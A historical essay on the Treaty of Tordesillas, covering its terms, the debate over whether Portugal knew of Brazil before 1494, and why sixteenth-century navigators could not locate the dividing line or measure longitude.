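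### Land found by 20 June 1494

Columbus had left Cádiz on his second voyage in September 1493. Ships he sent home in the winter had brought news in March, but in June he was exploring the south coast of Cuba, and nobody in Castile knew what he had found since. He might already have discovered land between the pope's line and the new one. That land would have belonged to Castile under the pope's bull, but to Portugal under the general rule of the treaty.

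The commissioners made a temporary rule for land that Castilian ships found up to 20 June 1494, thirteen days after the signing. They divided the 370 leagues between the Cape Verde Islands and the permanent line into two strips running from pole to pole. Portugal would get any such land in the first 250 leagues from the islands. Castile would get any in the remaining 120 leagues, although these were on Portugal's side of the permanent line. Land discovered in either strip after that date would belong to Portugal.

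| Island found by a Castilian ship | Found by 20 June 1494 | Found later |
|---|---|---|
| 200 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands | Portugal | Portugal |
| 300 leagues west | Castile | Portugal |
| 400 leagues west | Castile | Castile |

Thirteen days was too short a time to fit out a ship, cross the ocean and find an island, so neither crown could use the rule to start a race. It could only benefit Castilians already at sea. Ferdinand and Isabella could still claim anything Columbus had found in the outer strip, while John was sure of the inner 250 leagues regardless of what Columbus had found.

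All the islands Columbus had found lay well to the west of both strips. But if a league is 5.9 kilometres and the count starts from Santo Antão, the westernmost of the Cape Verde Islands, the outer strip ran from about 39 to 46 degrees west and crossed the north coast of Brazil. A Castilian ship that reached that part of the coast before 20 June would have won it for Castile.

### Oaths, pledges and penalties

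The commissioners took most of the enforcement terms from the Treaty of Alcáçovas, including the fine of 300,000 gold *doblas* for a side that broke the agreement. They renounced every law that might have released either crown from its obligations. They also pledged the property of both crowns and all their subjects, both land and movable goods.

The pledge was weak security because no court had authority over both kings. A creditor can normally ask a court to hand over pledged property, but if Castile had broken the treaty, Portugal could have collected the fine only by persuading Castile to pay or by seizing Castilian goods, which would probably have meant war.

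The oath mattered more, because both courts believed that a perjurer endangered his soul. The commissioners swore on the cross and the Gospels, "on the consciences" of the rulers they represented, and Ferdinand and Isabella later repeated the oath themselves. As in 1479, the commissioners also swore that the two crowns would neither seek nor use a papal release from the oath. This promise was more important in 1494 than in 1479, because the reigning pope had improved Castile's position at Portugal's expense the summer before.

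In the same passage the commissioners asked the pope to confirm the treaty and to punish anyone who broke it. History Today's *The World Divided at Tordesillas* asks whether the treaty refuted papal authority or extended it. Neither description fits very well. The two crowns were glad to have the pope's penalties behind their agreement, but they had made it without him and tried to make sure he could not undo it.

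### What the commissioners left out

The treaty does not define the length of a league or specify which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from, although the islands span nearly 300 kilometres from west to east. The commissioners may have expected the joint voyage to settle both points. They left the method of measurement to the experts on board, provided it did not disadvantage either side.

But those experts had to be unanimous, and the commissioners appointed no one to decide if they disagreed. Having equal numbers on each side made the survey fair but also allowed a deadlock. The commissioners also appointed no one to judge whether a discovery lay east or west of the line, or whether a crown had broken its promises. They had barred the pope from releasing anyone from their promises, and did not ask him to interpret the treaty.

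The treaty places its line "on the said ocean sea", meaning the Atlantic, and includes no line on the far side of the globe. A line from pole to pole divides the world into two halves only if it continues down the other side. The Spanish wording also ties each crown's rights to the direction in which its ships sailed. Portugal was to have what it found going east without crossing the line, and Castile what it found going west after crossing it. The English translation drops some of these phrases. No clause covers what would happen if the two met in Asia.

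Duve (2017), in *El Tratado de Tordesillas*, argues that the crowns were settling a quarrel about the Atlantic by a method they already knew, and that people began to read the line as half of a circle round the earth only in the early sixteenth century, as maps and globes improved. He disagrees with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who in 1950 described the treaty as the start of a new way of thinking, in which Europeans divided the whole globe with lines. The treaty's wording supports Duve, as does an agreement of 1495 in which Ferdinand and Isabella referred to the treaty as a division of "the ocean sea". However, the precedent he cites for the method is weaker than he suggests. He says the Treaty of Alcáçovas drew a line through the Canaries, but the envoys of 1479 reserved a region for Portugal without saying how far west it went.

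The commissioners also left out other Christian rulers and the people who lived in the lands they were dividing. Alexander had excepted lands that another Christian ruler already held, but the treaty has no such exception. Neither the French nor the English took part, and the commissioners did not consider what would happen to land that a third country's ships discovered. The bulls at least describe the inhabitants as future Christians, whom Castile had a duty to instruct. The treaty never mentions them, contains no duty to convert anyone, and implies that the lands were inhabited only by allowing for trade and conquest there.

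### Ratification and the bull of 1506

Each crown had a hundred days to ratify the treaty on parchment, with a hanging lead seal. Ferdinand and Isabella did so at Arévalo on 2 July 1494, and John at Setúbal on 5 September, ten days before the deadline. The commissioners had required the signature of Prince Juan, the heir to Castile, who had just turned sixteen, so that the next king would be personally bound. They did not require a Portuguese heir to sign. John's only legitimate son had died in 1491, and the succession was still uncertain. Each side kept the copy that the other had signed, and both survive, one in Lisbon and the other in Seville.

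Alexander VI died in 1503 without having confirmed the treaty. Either crown could ask for confirmation on its own, and Portugal eventually did. John's successor, Manuel I, had good reason to want it by then, because in 1500 Cabral had landed in Brazil and the Portuguese captain Gaspar Corte-Real had visited lands in the north-west Atlantic, and the Portuguese placed both on their side of the line. In the summer of 1505 a Portuguese embassy arrived in Rome to offer the king's obedience to Pope Julius II, and obtained several favours. Julius confirmed the treaty in the bull *Ea quae pro bono pacis* ("those things which, for the good of peace") on 24 January 1506.

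Julius told two Portuguese churchmen, the Archbishop of Braga and the Bishop of Viseu, to confirm the treaty on his behalf and to see that both kings kept it. The archbishop had led the embassy to Rome the year before, and the bishop was the cardinal who looked after Portugal's interests there. Julius admitted that he had no certain knowledge of the matter, and told them to confirm the agreement if the facts were as Manuel had described them.

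Manuel's description, as Julius repeated it, favoured Portugal. It began with an earlier papal grant giving John II the right to sail the ocean and keep what he found there, then described a dispute with Ferdinand over some islands called the Antilles. It left out Alexander's grants to Castile. It also left out the 370 leagues, so Julius approved a division of the ocean between "certain specified limits" without recording what they were.

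## What each side knew when the line was moved

The treaty put the line 270 leagues west of the pope's. In April 1500 the Portuguese captain Pedro Álvares Cabral, bound for India, landed between the two lines, near Porto Seguro in Brazil. Porto Seguro lies at about 39 degrees west. Assuming a league of 5.9 kilometres, that is just west of the pope's line, even measured from the westernmost of the Azores, and about 700 kilometres east of the treaty line. Historians still argue about whether John II knew the land was there when he asked for the extra leagues.

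### The way round Africa

John's envoys had asked for more room for ships bound for the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, and historians usually give the route to India as another reason for moving the line. The wind and current off south-west Africa both run north, against ships heading for the Cape of Good Hope. Dias got round the Cape in 1488 by sailing out to sea until he met westerly winds in the far south, then turning east.

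Vasco da Gama later made a rule of this. Thomaz (2009), in *D. Manuel, a Índia e o Brasil*, quotes the sailing instructions that Gama drew up for Cabral. The fleet was to sail south from the Cape Verde Islands for as long as the wind stayed behind it, turning south-west if it had to change course. When the wind was no longer favourable, it was to head out to sea until the Cape of Good Hope lay due east. Gama expected this route to mean a shorter passage, less damage from shipworm and a healthier crew.

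A ship on this course comes close to 31 degrees west, where the pope's line ran if measured from the Cape Verde Islands. Portuguese fleets would have sailed along the edge of Castile's zone or inside it. But Gama wrote his instructions in 1500, and there is no record of anyone making the wide swing before he did in 1497. In 1494 John's pilots had Dias's experience of the far south and long practice in swinging out into the Atlantic on the way home from Guinea. They probably already wanted room to the south-west, but that is an inference from what they did later.

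Thomaz goes too far when he concludes that the two crowns were bargaining over land and not sea room. He points out that Castilian ships had to cross Portugal's waters in any case, that Portuguese ships had to pass the Canaries, and that the common opinion of the time was that nobody could own the sea. But John's commission of 8 March 1494 to his envoys, which Harrisse quotes in *The Diplomatic History of America* (1897), empowered them to divide "the sea" in which the islands lay. The pope had also just threatened to excommunicate people for sailing to the wrong places. And although Castile obtained a right of passage through John's zone, he asked for none through Castile's, perhaps because he thought 370 leagues gave his ships all the room they needed.

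The figure of 370 leagues can also be explained without secret knowledge. The envoys had asked for a line halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and Columbus's discoveries. On a modern map, the eastern end of Hispaniola is about 770 leagues from the westernmost Cape Verde island, and half of that is 385. Nobody in 1494 could measure the distance so well, but a rough halfway point would have been somewhere near 370.

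### What Castile had to go on

Ferdinand and Isabella had Columbus's report of his first voyage and, from March 1494, news of his second. Both concerned Caribbean islands, which he took for the outskirts of Asia. During the talks of August 1493, the court sent for Jaime Ferrer, a cosmographer, with his world map and instruments. The monarchs also asked Columbus for the islands' position in degrees. According to Harrisse, he kept the position to himself, so Castile was negotiating a boundary without a good idea of how far west its discoveries lay.

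If Columbus had reached Asia, the strip that Portugal wanted was open water on the way there, worth much less than Asia itself. Ferrer told the monarchs in February 1495 that, as he understood the treaty, everything westwards as far round as the Arabian gulf would be theirs if their ships got there first. On that view, they had given up some ocean, and in return Portugal had recognised their title to all the rest and kept Almeida's fleet at home. This is the most likely reason they agreed, though they never set out their reasons. In August 1494 they told Columbus only that the arrangement seemed to them to have the "least inconvenience".

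Columbus never accepted the new line. When he settled his estate on his heirs in 1498, he still described the line as 100 leagues out, and he repeated this in his will. He had a personal interest, because his office of admiral and its income began at the line.

Castile did receive one warning, a rumour of rich southern lands that came out of the monarchs' conversations with the Portuguese envoys and lay behind their letter to Columbus of 5 September 1493. People expected these lands to be the richest of all because of their position under the sun. Thomaz explains that many then believed the sun's heat bred gold and precious stones in the ground, so the best places to look were near the equator. The monarchs also reported that a Portuguese caravel had left Madeira to explore westwards.

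But the rumour placed the land east of the pope's line, and the 270-league strip that the monarchs surrendered nine months later lay west of it. They knew that Portugal hoped for land in the south but had no particular reason to look for it in that strip.

### The evidence that Portugal knew of Brazil

The best evidence for John's belief comes from Columbus. At the start of his third voyage, in 1498, he wrote that he wanted to test the opinion of King John, who had said there was a mainland to the south and had quarrelled with Castile over it. According to the passage, which the Dominican friar and historian Bartolomé de las Casas preserved, John had been certain of finding "famous lands" within his limits. On Santiago, in the Cape Verde Islands, the leading men told Columbus that an island could be seen south-west of Fogo and that John had been strongly inclined to send ships that way. Columbus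 sailed south to the latitude of Sierra Leone, crossed the ocean and reached the mainland near the mouth of the Orinoco, well west of Portugal's line.

Columbus had spoken with John in 1493 and had no obvious reason to credit him with foresight. His account and the monarchs' letter are together good evidence that John expected to find land. They also count against a Portuguese discovery before 1494, because John would presumably not have wanted to send ships to look for land he had already found.

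The only direct statement that the king of Portugal had found Brazil before the treaty dates from 1527, thirty-three years after it was made. Robert Thorne, a Bristol merchant living in Seville, wrote that when the two crowns made their division, the king had already discovered islands opposite Cape Verde and part of a mainland to the south, called the land of Brazil. Thorne gave no source. Cabral's astronomer, Master John, wrote that the king could see the new land on a map belonging to one Pero Vaz Bisagudo, but Thomaz thinks the drawing was guesswork. Master John himself took the place for an island or a group of islands, as did Pero Vaz de Caminha, who wrote the fullest account of the landing.

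Duarte Pacheco Pereira, the probable witness to the treaty, has attracted more attention. From about 1505 he was writing a guide to navigation for King Manuel, *Esmeraldo de Situ Orbis*, which George Kimble translated for the Hakluyt Society (1936). In it he recalls the year 1498, "in which your Highness ordered us to discover the Western region", and says that a very large land beyond the ocean "has been discovered and navigated", from 70 degrees north of the equator to 28½ degrees south.

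Pacheco does not say who discovered it. No single voyage could have covered nearly a hundred degrees of latitude in a year, so he was probably combining what several expeditions had found by the time he wrote. The encyclopedia entry *Pereira, Duarte Pacheco* doubts that he went to Brazil in 1498, since the claim depends on one obscure passage. Thomaz answers that a later chapter identifies the land as Brazil. He accepts that Manuel sent Pacheco towards it, but leaves open whether Pacheco landed, saw the coast from the sea or did neither. Even if Pacheco landed, it was four years after the treaty and on the orders of a different king. If Manuel had to send him to discover the place in 1498, that is evidence against John having found it earlier.

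Some writers find a further clue in the treaty's temporary rule for land that Castilian ships found by 20 June 1494. Bahia.ws' *Priority and intentionality in the discovery of Brazil in 1500* argues that John would not have let Castile keep such land more than 250 leagues out unless he knew he would lose nothing by it. But the outer strip crossed the north coast of Brazil, so John would have been risking part of that coast if he knew about it. Even if he knew nothing, he had little reason to worry, because only thirteen days remained for new discoveries under the rule. The same article reports that the Portuguese historian Abel Fontoura da Costa was more cautious, granting only that Manuel and his advisers suspected a mainland before Cabral sailed.

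### Cabral's landfall

Cabral left Lisbon on 9 March 1500 and reached Brazil in the week after Easter. Some sixteenth-century chroniclers blamed a storm for taking him there, but neither Caminha nor Master John, who were both on the voyage, mentions one. Naval officers and geographers who have studied the route conclude that wind and current did not require Cabral to go so far west. Thomaz agrees that someone turned the fleet west on purpose.

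It is less clear whether Cabral's landing in Brazil was planned. Kimble writes that Cabral had orders to touch at the Brazilian coast. Gama's written instructions for the voyage include no such stop, and Thomaz gives several reasons for doubting that King Manuel added one in secret. A single caravel could have explored the coast more cheaply and discreetly. Taking the whole India fleet there exposed it to reefs and to delay that might have made it miss the monsoon winds in the Indian Ocean. After the landing, Cabral's captains met in council and decided to send their supply ship home with the news, which took away about 7 per cent of the fleet's men. They would hardly have debated this if the king had already planned it.

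Manuel was also slow to treat the discovery as important. His first known announcement of it to Ferdinand and Isabella dates from July 1501, about a year after the supply ship reached Lisbon. The letter was about India, with one short paragraph on Brazil, which he valued as a place where ships could take on water and make repairs.

Thomaz's simplest explanation is that Cabral regretted not stopping for water in the Cape Verde Islands, so he went to look for the land that people said lay to the west. Thomaz also suggests that courtiers who disliked Manuel's plans for a crusade in the East encouraged someone on board to find an alternative in the Atlantic, but he offers no document for this.

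Even if Cabral turned west deliberately in 1500, the Portuguese need not have known about land there before 1494. By the time he sailed, Columbus had reached the South American mainland and the news had spread. Four expeditions had left Andalusia in 1499 to follow up on his discovery.

### The policy of secrecy

No log, order, map or letter from before June 1494 records a Portuguese landing in Brazil. The Portuguese historian Jaime Cortesão (1884–1960) argued that this was because the crown had a policy of secrecy, hiding its discoveries from rivals and keeping them out of the chronicles. Supporters of an early discovery also look for indirect evidence. Pambazuka News' *Brazil and Africa* points to missing royal documents from 1493 to 1495 and to records of ship's biscuit as a sign of unrecorded voyages, though biscuit records can't show where the ships went.

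The American historian Samuel Eliot Morison attacked this reasoning in *Portuguese Voyages to America in the Fifteenth Century* (1940). He argued that if silence in the archives counts as proof of secrecy, one can claim any voyage, and the case looks better the less evidence there is. Bailey Diffie, another American historian, added in 1969 that the crown could not have kept such news secret because Portugal was full of foreign merchants and sailors who wrote home about what they heard. *Historiographical Reconsiderations on the Theory of Sigil by Jaime Cortesão* tries to defend part of the theory and says it "has only been criticized negatively".

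Cortesão was right that Portuguese kings kept secrets, and Thomaz gives two good examples. In 1501 a fleet sent to help Venice against the Turks carried hidden orders to seize the port of Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria, on the way. In 1519 Manuel secretly sent Jorge de Brito to build a fort in the Moluccas, and the papers appointing him falsely gave the site as Sumatra. But historians know about both cases because they left evidence. Ferdinand and Isabella learned of John's hopes of land to the south within weeks, while the talks of 1493 were still going on.

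Thomaz also objects that secrecy had no purpose once the treaty had given Portugal the land. This argument is strong for Cabral but weak for John, who had every reason to keep quiet while he was still bargaining. The archives also have gaps, partly because of the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, so the lack of a record does not prove there was no voyage. John's suspicion of land in the south is well documented, but the case for a sighting before the treaty is inferred, mostly from events after 1497.

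### A bargain between two guesses

John could have wanted the strip more than Castile did without having seen Brazil, if he thought land there was more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that land in the strip would be worth 100 to either crown, and that Castile puts the chance of finding any at 5 per cent while Portugal puts it at 50 per cent. If Portugal offers concessions worth 20 in exchange for the strip, both crowns can expect to gain.

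| | Castile | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of land | 5% | 50% |
| Expected value of the strip | 5 | 50 |
| Expected gain from the exchange | 15 | 30 |
| Result if there is land | loses 80 | gains 80 |
| Result if there is none | gains 20 | loses 20 |

Both crowns expect to gain, as they would at any price between 5 and 50. Castile thinks it is getting a good price for something almost worthless.

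But Portugal's insistence on the strip may itself be evidence of land there. Suppose Portugal would insist nine times out of ten if there were land, because its sailors would have picked up signs of it, and one time out of ten if there were none. In 1,000 such negotiations, Castile would expect Portugal to insist in 45 where there is land and 95 where there is none. Once Portugal has insisted, the chance of land is therefore 45 in 140, or 32 per cent. The strip is now worth 32 to Castile, which should refuse the offer of 20.

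The need for sea room changes this calculation. If Portugal wants space for its ships whether or not there is land, it might insist eight times out of ten even when the strip is empty. Castile would then expect Portugal to insist in 760 cases without land and in the same 45 with it. The chance of land rises only to 5.6 per cent, so Castile accepts the 20. The explanation about ships can hide the signal equally well whether it is true or false, and in 1494 it was probably true.

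The real percentages cannot be recovered, and the value of what Portugal gave up by recognising Castile's rights in the west is hard to estimate. Still, the example fits the historian J. H. Parry's 1973 judgement, quoted by de Grijs (2020) in *European Longitude Prizes I. Longitude Determination in the Spanish Empire*. Parry wrote that both sides must have known that nobody could fix such a vague boundary accurately, and that "each thought that the other was deceived". He called the result a diplomatic triumph for Portugal, which had secured the true route to India and most of the South Atlantic.

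Neither court is known to have boasted of deceiving the other, so Parry inferred what they thought from what each stood to gain. Castile could believe it had kept the short route to Asia and given up only empty sea, while John could believe he had protected the route round Africa and had a fair chance of gaining land as well.

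## Why no one could find the line

In 1494, neither the Spanish nor the Portuguese court could have told a captain where his zone ended. Sailors had no way to measure longitude at sea, and the commissioners had left the treaty's terms so loose that even with perfect instruments, sailors could have placed the line in several positions.

### Latitude, longitude and time

A navigator could find latitude from the pole star, or by measuring the height of the noon sun and using a table to correct it for the date. Salinas (1997), in *Estado, Diplomacia y Cosmografía en el Renacimiento*, reports that most fifteenth-century sailors knew both methods, though the second required some mathematics.

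Longitude is harder to find than latitude because two ships on the same parallel see the same stars at the same heights, except that the ship farther west sees them later. The earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, so an hour's difference in local time corresponds to 15 degrees of longitude, and four minutes to one degree. If it is noon on a ship and 1:28 in the afternoon at the Cape Verde Islands, the ship is 22 degrees west of the islands and roughly on the treaty line.

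A navigator could get his local time from the sun, but to know the time at the islands he needed either a clock set there or an event visible from both places. A clock that lost a minute a day would be 20 minutes slow after 20 days, an error of five degrees of longitude, or about 550 kilometres at the equator. According to de Grijs, Columbus's son Ferdinand called for accurate clocks on Spanish ships as early as 1524.

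### Dead reckoning, eclipses and the compass

In practice pilots used dead reckoning, estimating their position from speed, time and course. Even their unit of distance, the league, was partly an estimate. Salinas explains that it was supposed to be the distance a caravel sailed in an hour under normal conditions. Currents moved the ship without the pilot noticing, and his errors could add up from day to day. On the way home in 1493, Columbus and his pilots disagreed about their position by 150 leagues, or more than eight degrees of longitude.

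Hipparchus, a Greek astronomer of the second century BC, had thought of using lunar eclipses to find longitude. An eclipse happens at the same moment everywhere it is visible, so two observers can compare their local times and work out how far apart they are in longitude. A lone traveller could use a table of predicted times instead of a second observer. But eclipses are rare, and their exact start and end are hard to judge. An error of a quarter of an hour changes the result by almost four degrees. The Spanish royal cosmographer Alonso de Santa Cruz, who described twelve ways of finding longitude in a book of 1555, thought the eclipse method was practical only on land. He also placed Mexico City 217½ degrees of longitude from Genoa, about twice the real figure.

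The compass seemed to offer a method that did not depend on time. A needle usually points a little to one side of true north, and this angle, the variation, changes from place to place. In European waters Columbus's needles pointed slightly east of north, but in September 1492, in mid-Atlantic, they swung to the west of it. Cerezo Martínez (1994), in *El meridiano y el antimeridiano de Tordesillas*, thinks this swing led Columbus to propose the pope's line, but the description he quotes from Columbus dates from the third voyage, several years later.

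If the compass needle's variation from true north changed steadily from east to west, a navigator could use it to find his longitude. Felipe Guillén, an apothecary in Seville, seems to have suggested this in 1525, and Santa Cruz built an instrument for it. Around 1540 the Portuguese navigator João de Castro measured the variation on the way to India, and his figures did not fit the theory. Santa Cruz gave up the idea, but others kept trying for a century. Sebastian Cabot, Spain's chief pilot, offered Philip II another method, which by Harrisse's reckoning would have caused errors of up to sixty degrees of longitude.

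### The compact of 1495

Ferdinand and Isabella prepared for the joint voyage. On 30 July 1494, four weeks after ratifying the treaty, they asked the University of Salamanca for people who knew astronomy and cosmography. They also consulted Jaime Ferrer again, and in 1495 he proposed finding the line from latitude, which a navigator could measure, instead of from distance sailed.

In the procedure Salinas describes, a ship would leave the Cape Verde Islands at 15° N and steer one compass point, or 11¼ degrees, north of west until it reached 18°20′ N, then turn due south. When it got back to 15° N, it would be 370 leagues west of the islands.

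Ferrer's geometry is sound. He counted up to 21⅞ leagues to a degree, so the climb of 3⅓ degrees comes to 73 leagues. A ship on that course makes about five leagues west for every league north, which gives 367 leagues. But the triangle is very flat, so a small error in course causes a large error in distance. If the ship actually sailed one degree closer to due west, it would end up 37 leagues too far west. Compass variation or a current could easily cause an error of that size. Ferrer himself warned that only someone who was at once a cosmographer, an arithmetician and a sailor could use the method.

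The treaty's deadline of early April 1495 passed without a voyage. On 7 May, at Madrid, Ferdinand and Isabella signed a compact with Portugal that postponed the voyage. They said that the experts would do better to settle their method before they left than to argue about it at sea, and that it was useless to send ships before anyone had found land in that part of the ocean.

Davenport (1917), in *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States*, prints the text. Equal numbers of astronomers, pilots and sailors were to meet on the frontier between the kingdoms in September (July in a draft of 15 April) and agree unanimously on a method. If either crown then found land where it seemed possible to fix the line, it could notify the other, and the two would have ten months to mark it. The monarchs also promised to order, under severe penalties, that all new charts of the ocean show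 the line.

The postponement made sense because at the latitude of the Cape Verde Islands the line crosses open water, where nobody could put up a marker. To reach the coast of Brazil, the ships would have had to turn south and follow the meridian for about 1,800 kilometres. But under the compact, the voyage also no longer had a fixed date and would happen only if one of the crowns asked for it.

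Davenport finds that the crowns did not carry out the main terms, and that neither seems to have planned an expedition to find the line until about 1512. The order to mapmakers had no more effect. Juan de la Cosa, Columbus's former pilot, left the line off his world map of 1500. The oldest surviving map that shows it is the Cantino map, a copy made in Lisbon in 1502 for an agent of the Duke of Ferrara. By then Cabral had landed in Brazil, and either crown could have asked for the line to be marked there. Harrisse suggests that they let the matter rest because nobody had yet tried to settle the stretch of north coast where the line was thought to come ashore, so a difference of three or four degrees mattered little in practice.

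### Working out 370 leagues

Suppose that the experts had sailed with perfect instruments. They would still have had to turn 370 leagues into degrees, using this formula:

degrees west = 370 ÷ (leagues per degree × cosine of the latitude)

The cosine accounts for the way meridians converge toward the poles. At 16° N, roughly the latitude of the Cape Verde Islands, a degree of longitude is 96 per cent as long as at the equator. The treaty had the ships sail due west from the islands, so strictly speaking the calculation should follow that parallel. However, some charts of the time showed every degree at the same length, as if the whole ocean lay on the equator. Cerezo Martínez infers that Columbus used this method for the chart he sent home from his second voyage. The chart reached the court by April 1494, two months before the treaty.

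If a degree at the equator is 17½ leagues, a degree of longitude at 16° N is 16.8 leagues, and the treaty's 370 leagues span 22.0 degrees. Harrisse places the two ends of the Cape Verde group at 22°45′ and 25°25′ W. Counting from the western end puts the line at 47.4° W, and counting from the eastern end puts it at 44.7° W.

| Leagues to a degree | Latitude used | Degrees west of the islands | Line, from the easternmost island | Line, from the westernmost island |
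|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17½ | Equator | 21.1 | 43.9° W | 46.6° W |
| 16⅔ | Equator | 22.2 | 45.0° W | 47.6° W |
| 17½ | 16° N | 22.0 | 44.7° W | 47.4° W |
| 16⅔ | 16° N | 23.1 | 45.8° W | 48.5° W |

The eight results, all fair readings of the treaty, place the line between about 44° and 48½° W, a range of some 510 kilometres at the equator. The port of Santos, at about 46° W, would be Castilian under some of these readings and Portuguese under others.

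These figures use only the two most common values for the number of leagues in a degree. Columbus counted 14⅙ leagues to a degree, so 370 leagues would span 26 degrees at the equator, while Ferrer's count of 21⅞ would give 17. If the league is instead treated as a fixed length of 5.9 kilometres, an actual degree at the equator holds nearly 19 leagues, and the line falls at about 46° W when measured from the westernmost Cape Verde island.

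### Estimates from 1495 to 1529

Several cosmographers and mapmakers did choose a position for the line. Harrisse worked out where their lines would fall, both on the globe as each man imagined it and on the real earth.

| Source | How it places the line | On its maker's globe | On the real earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrer, 1495 | 18° west of Fogo, in the Cape Verde Islands | 42°25′ W | 45°37′ W |
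| Cantino map, 1502 | Drawn across the Brazilian coast | – | 42°30′ W |
| Enciso, 1518 | 370 leagues west of Fogo, at 16⅔ to a degree | 47°24′ W | 45°38′ W |
| Spanish experts, 1524 | 22° and nearly 9 miles west of Santo Antão | 47°17′ W | 46°36′ W |
| Portuguese globe, 1524 | 21½° west of Santo Antão | about 46°40′ W | – |
| Ribeiro map, 1529 | Drawn across the Brazilian coast | 44°45′ W | 49°45′ W |

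Martín Fernández de Enciso was a Spanish geographer who had travelled in the Americas, and Diogo Ribeiro was the chief mapmaker of Charles V. Both sets of figures from 1524 come from the conference near Badajoz, which broke down over the Moluccas. Harrisse gives no longitude for the Portuguese globe, so the figure in the table is the position he uses for Santo Antão plus 21½ degrees. De Grijs prints 47°37′ for Ferrer's line on the real earth, but this looks like a slip, since Harrisse adds 24°25′ and 21°12′, which makes 45°37′.

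Ferrer's and Enciso's calculations show how much the line's position in degrees depended on the assumed size of the earth. Harrisse assumed that they used the same league, of about 6.15 kilometres, and both measured from Fogo. But Ferrer made the earth 21 per cent too big and Enciso made it almost 8 per cent too small, so 370 leagues covered about 18 degrees on Ferrer's globe and 23 on Enciso's. Two ships using the two men's degrees to find the line would have stopped five degrees apart, even though sailing 370 of these leagues would have taken both to the same place.

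Ferrer's figures place the site of Rio de Janeiro on either side of the line, depending on whether the distance is measured in degrees or in leagues. His line passes about 40 miles east of the site if measured in degrees, which puts the site on Castile's side, and about 150 miles west if measured in leagues, which puts it on Portugal's.

Estimates of the line's position on the real earth range from 42½° to 49¾° W, a spread of about 800 kilometres at the equator. Both extremes come from maps whose scales Harrisse had little confidence in. The Cantino map puts the line at 57½° W by its own scale, but Harrisse preferred to judge by where the line crosses the coast, which gave him 42½°. Ribeiro's map puts it at 44°45′ by its own degrees and at 52°47′ by its distance from Cape São Roque. Harrisse admitted that he had to guess, and took the bay where Ribeiro's line comes ashore to be the western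 mouth of the Amazon, which gave him 49¾°. Elsewhere in the same book he puts that line at 48½°.

The written calculations agree much more closely. Ferrer, Enciso and the Spanish experts of 1524 all place the line between 45½° and 46¾° W on the real earth, though they agree partly because Harrisse assumed the same league length for Ferrer and Enciso. He got a similar result, 45°17′ W, from a description of Spain's official chart in the 1540s. The Spanish and Portuguese figures of 1524 also differ by only a little over half a degree when both are counted in degrees from Santo Antão.

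Some estimates reflected the estimator's interests more than geography. In January 1518 Alonso de Zuazo, a Spanish judge in Hispaniola, told the future Charles V that Portugal was entitled to at most thirty leagues of Brazil, counting from Cape St Augustine, but held more than two hundred. If he meant leagues due west, his line ran near 37° W, far east of anyone else's. Zuazo said he had sent a pilot to the cape at his own expense to check.

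### Faults in the drafting and limits of the instruments

The commissioners of 1494 could have prevented much of this disagreement. The highest and lowest results of the worked calculation differ by 4.6 degrees. The choice of island accounts for about 2.7 degrees of this, the number of leagues in a degree for 1.1 and the choice of parallel for 0.9. One sentence placing the line 22 degrees west of the western cape of Santo Antão would have removed all three sources of disagreement. An angle does not depend on the length of a league or the size of the earth. The two crowns had learned this by 1529, when they gave the distance of their Pacific line in degrees as well as leagues.

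Even with a better-worded treaty, a pilot could not have known when he had sailed 22 degrees of longitude. The commissioners would have needed a different kind of boundary for pilots to find it. John II had first asked for a line along the latitude of the Canaries, which any competent navigator could have found, but it would have given Portugal everything Columbus had discovered. A cape or a river mouth would also have worked as a marker, but in 1494 neither side had charted one near the line.

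The joint voyage could have settled where the line ran even if the experts misjudged the distance, because their decision was to be permanent. A marker on the Brazilian coast a few degrees out of place would have settled ownership as well as an accurate one. Without the voyage, each crown could choose the starting island, the length of a league and the estimate of the globe's size that suited it.

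### The longitude prizes

Philip II of Spain offered 6,000 ducats in 1567 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea. In 1598 his son Philip III added a pension of 2,000 ducats a year and up to 1,000 for expenses. The House of Trade in Seville, the crown agency in charge of shipping to the Americas, judged the proposals. De Grijs traces the Spanish crown's interest to the uncertainty over the line. That explanation fits the first offer better than the second, because by 1598 the same king ruled Spain and Portugal, and he probably cared more about ships reaching port safely.

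Most of the early entrants relied on the compass. Luís da Fonseca Coutinho, who was Portuguese, claimed to have a "fixed needle" that would reveal longitude. The Council of the Indies, which advised the king on the American colonies, backed him in 1607. Under his plan, each ship in the trial carried six compasses so that the crew could compare readings. The first trial failed, and he redesigned the needles for a second. In June 1610, after tests on land and at sea, a panel of cosmographers and pilots found the method unsound, and he lost the 6,000 ducats the king had agreed to pay him.

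His rival Juan Luis Arias de Loyola did no better. The king granted him a large income in 1612, but new tests on land showed that his method was not precise enough. Lorenzo Ferrer Maldonado secured a promise in 1615 of 5,000 ducats if his method worked, but he kept making excuses not to sail on the trial voyage. Pilots tested the compass again on an expedition to the Strait of Magellan in 1618–1619, without success.

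Galileo offered Spain a method for finding longitude at sea using the moons of Jupiter. He had discovered four of them in 1610, and he worked out when each would pass into the planet's shadow. A navigator who saw this happen could compare his local time with the time in Galileo's tables. The Spanish objected that nobody could use a telescope on a moving ship, and that a navigator also needed his position by day and under cloud. In 1617 Galileo tried out a helmet fitted with a telescope, sitting on a chair in a small boat that floated in a pool on a ship's deck. He conceded that even on land the observer's heartbeat could make Jupiter jump out of view. Spain turned him down repeatedly over sixteen years.

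The Flemish astronomer Michael van Langren proposed timing when sunlight reached particular mountains on the moon. He claimed that his method was accurate to within five leagues even at the equator, but the mountains light up too gradually to give an exact time. Pedro de Ureña, a blind astronomer in Spain, had a more promising idea. By 1615 he had worked out how to find longitude from the moon's position among the stars, and his pupil Juan Caramuel submitted the method around 1630. Navigators later adopted this method, known as lunar distances, once they had much better tables of the moon's movements.

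Spain never paid any of the entrants more than expenses. Miguel de Cervantes mocked the search in a 1613 story about a mathematician who has been hunting for the "fixed point" for twenty-two years. The trials showed that the compass could not give longitude. The clock that Ferdinand Columbus had wanted in 1524 did not exist until the English clockmaker John Harrison built his marine timekeeper of 1759, nine years after Spain and Portugal had abolished the line.

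Instruments for measuring longitude improved sooner on land than at sea. From the seventeenth century, astronomers used Jupiter's moons to measure longitudes on land, including many on the coasts of the South Atlantic. They could have worked out how far west a place in Brazil lay, but Spain and Portugal had still not agreed which island to measure from or how many leagues made a degree.

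## The Moluccas and the sale at Zaragoza in 1529

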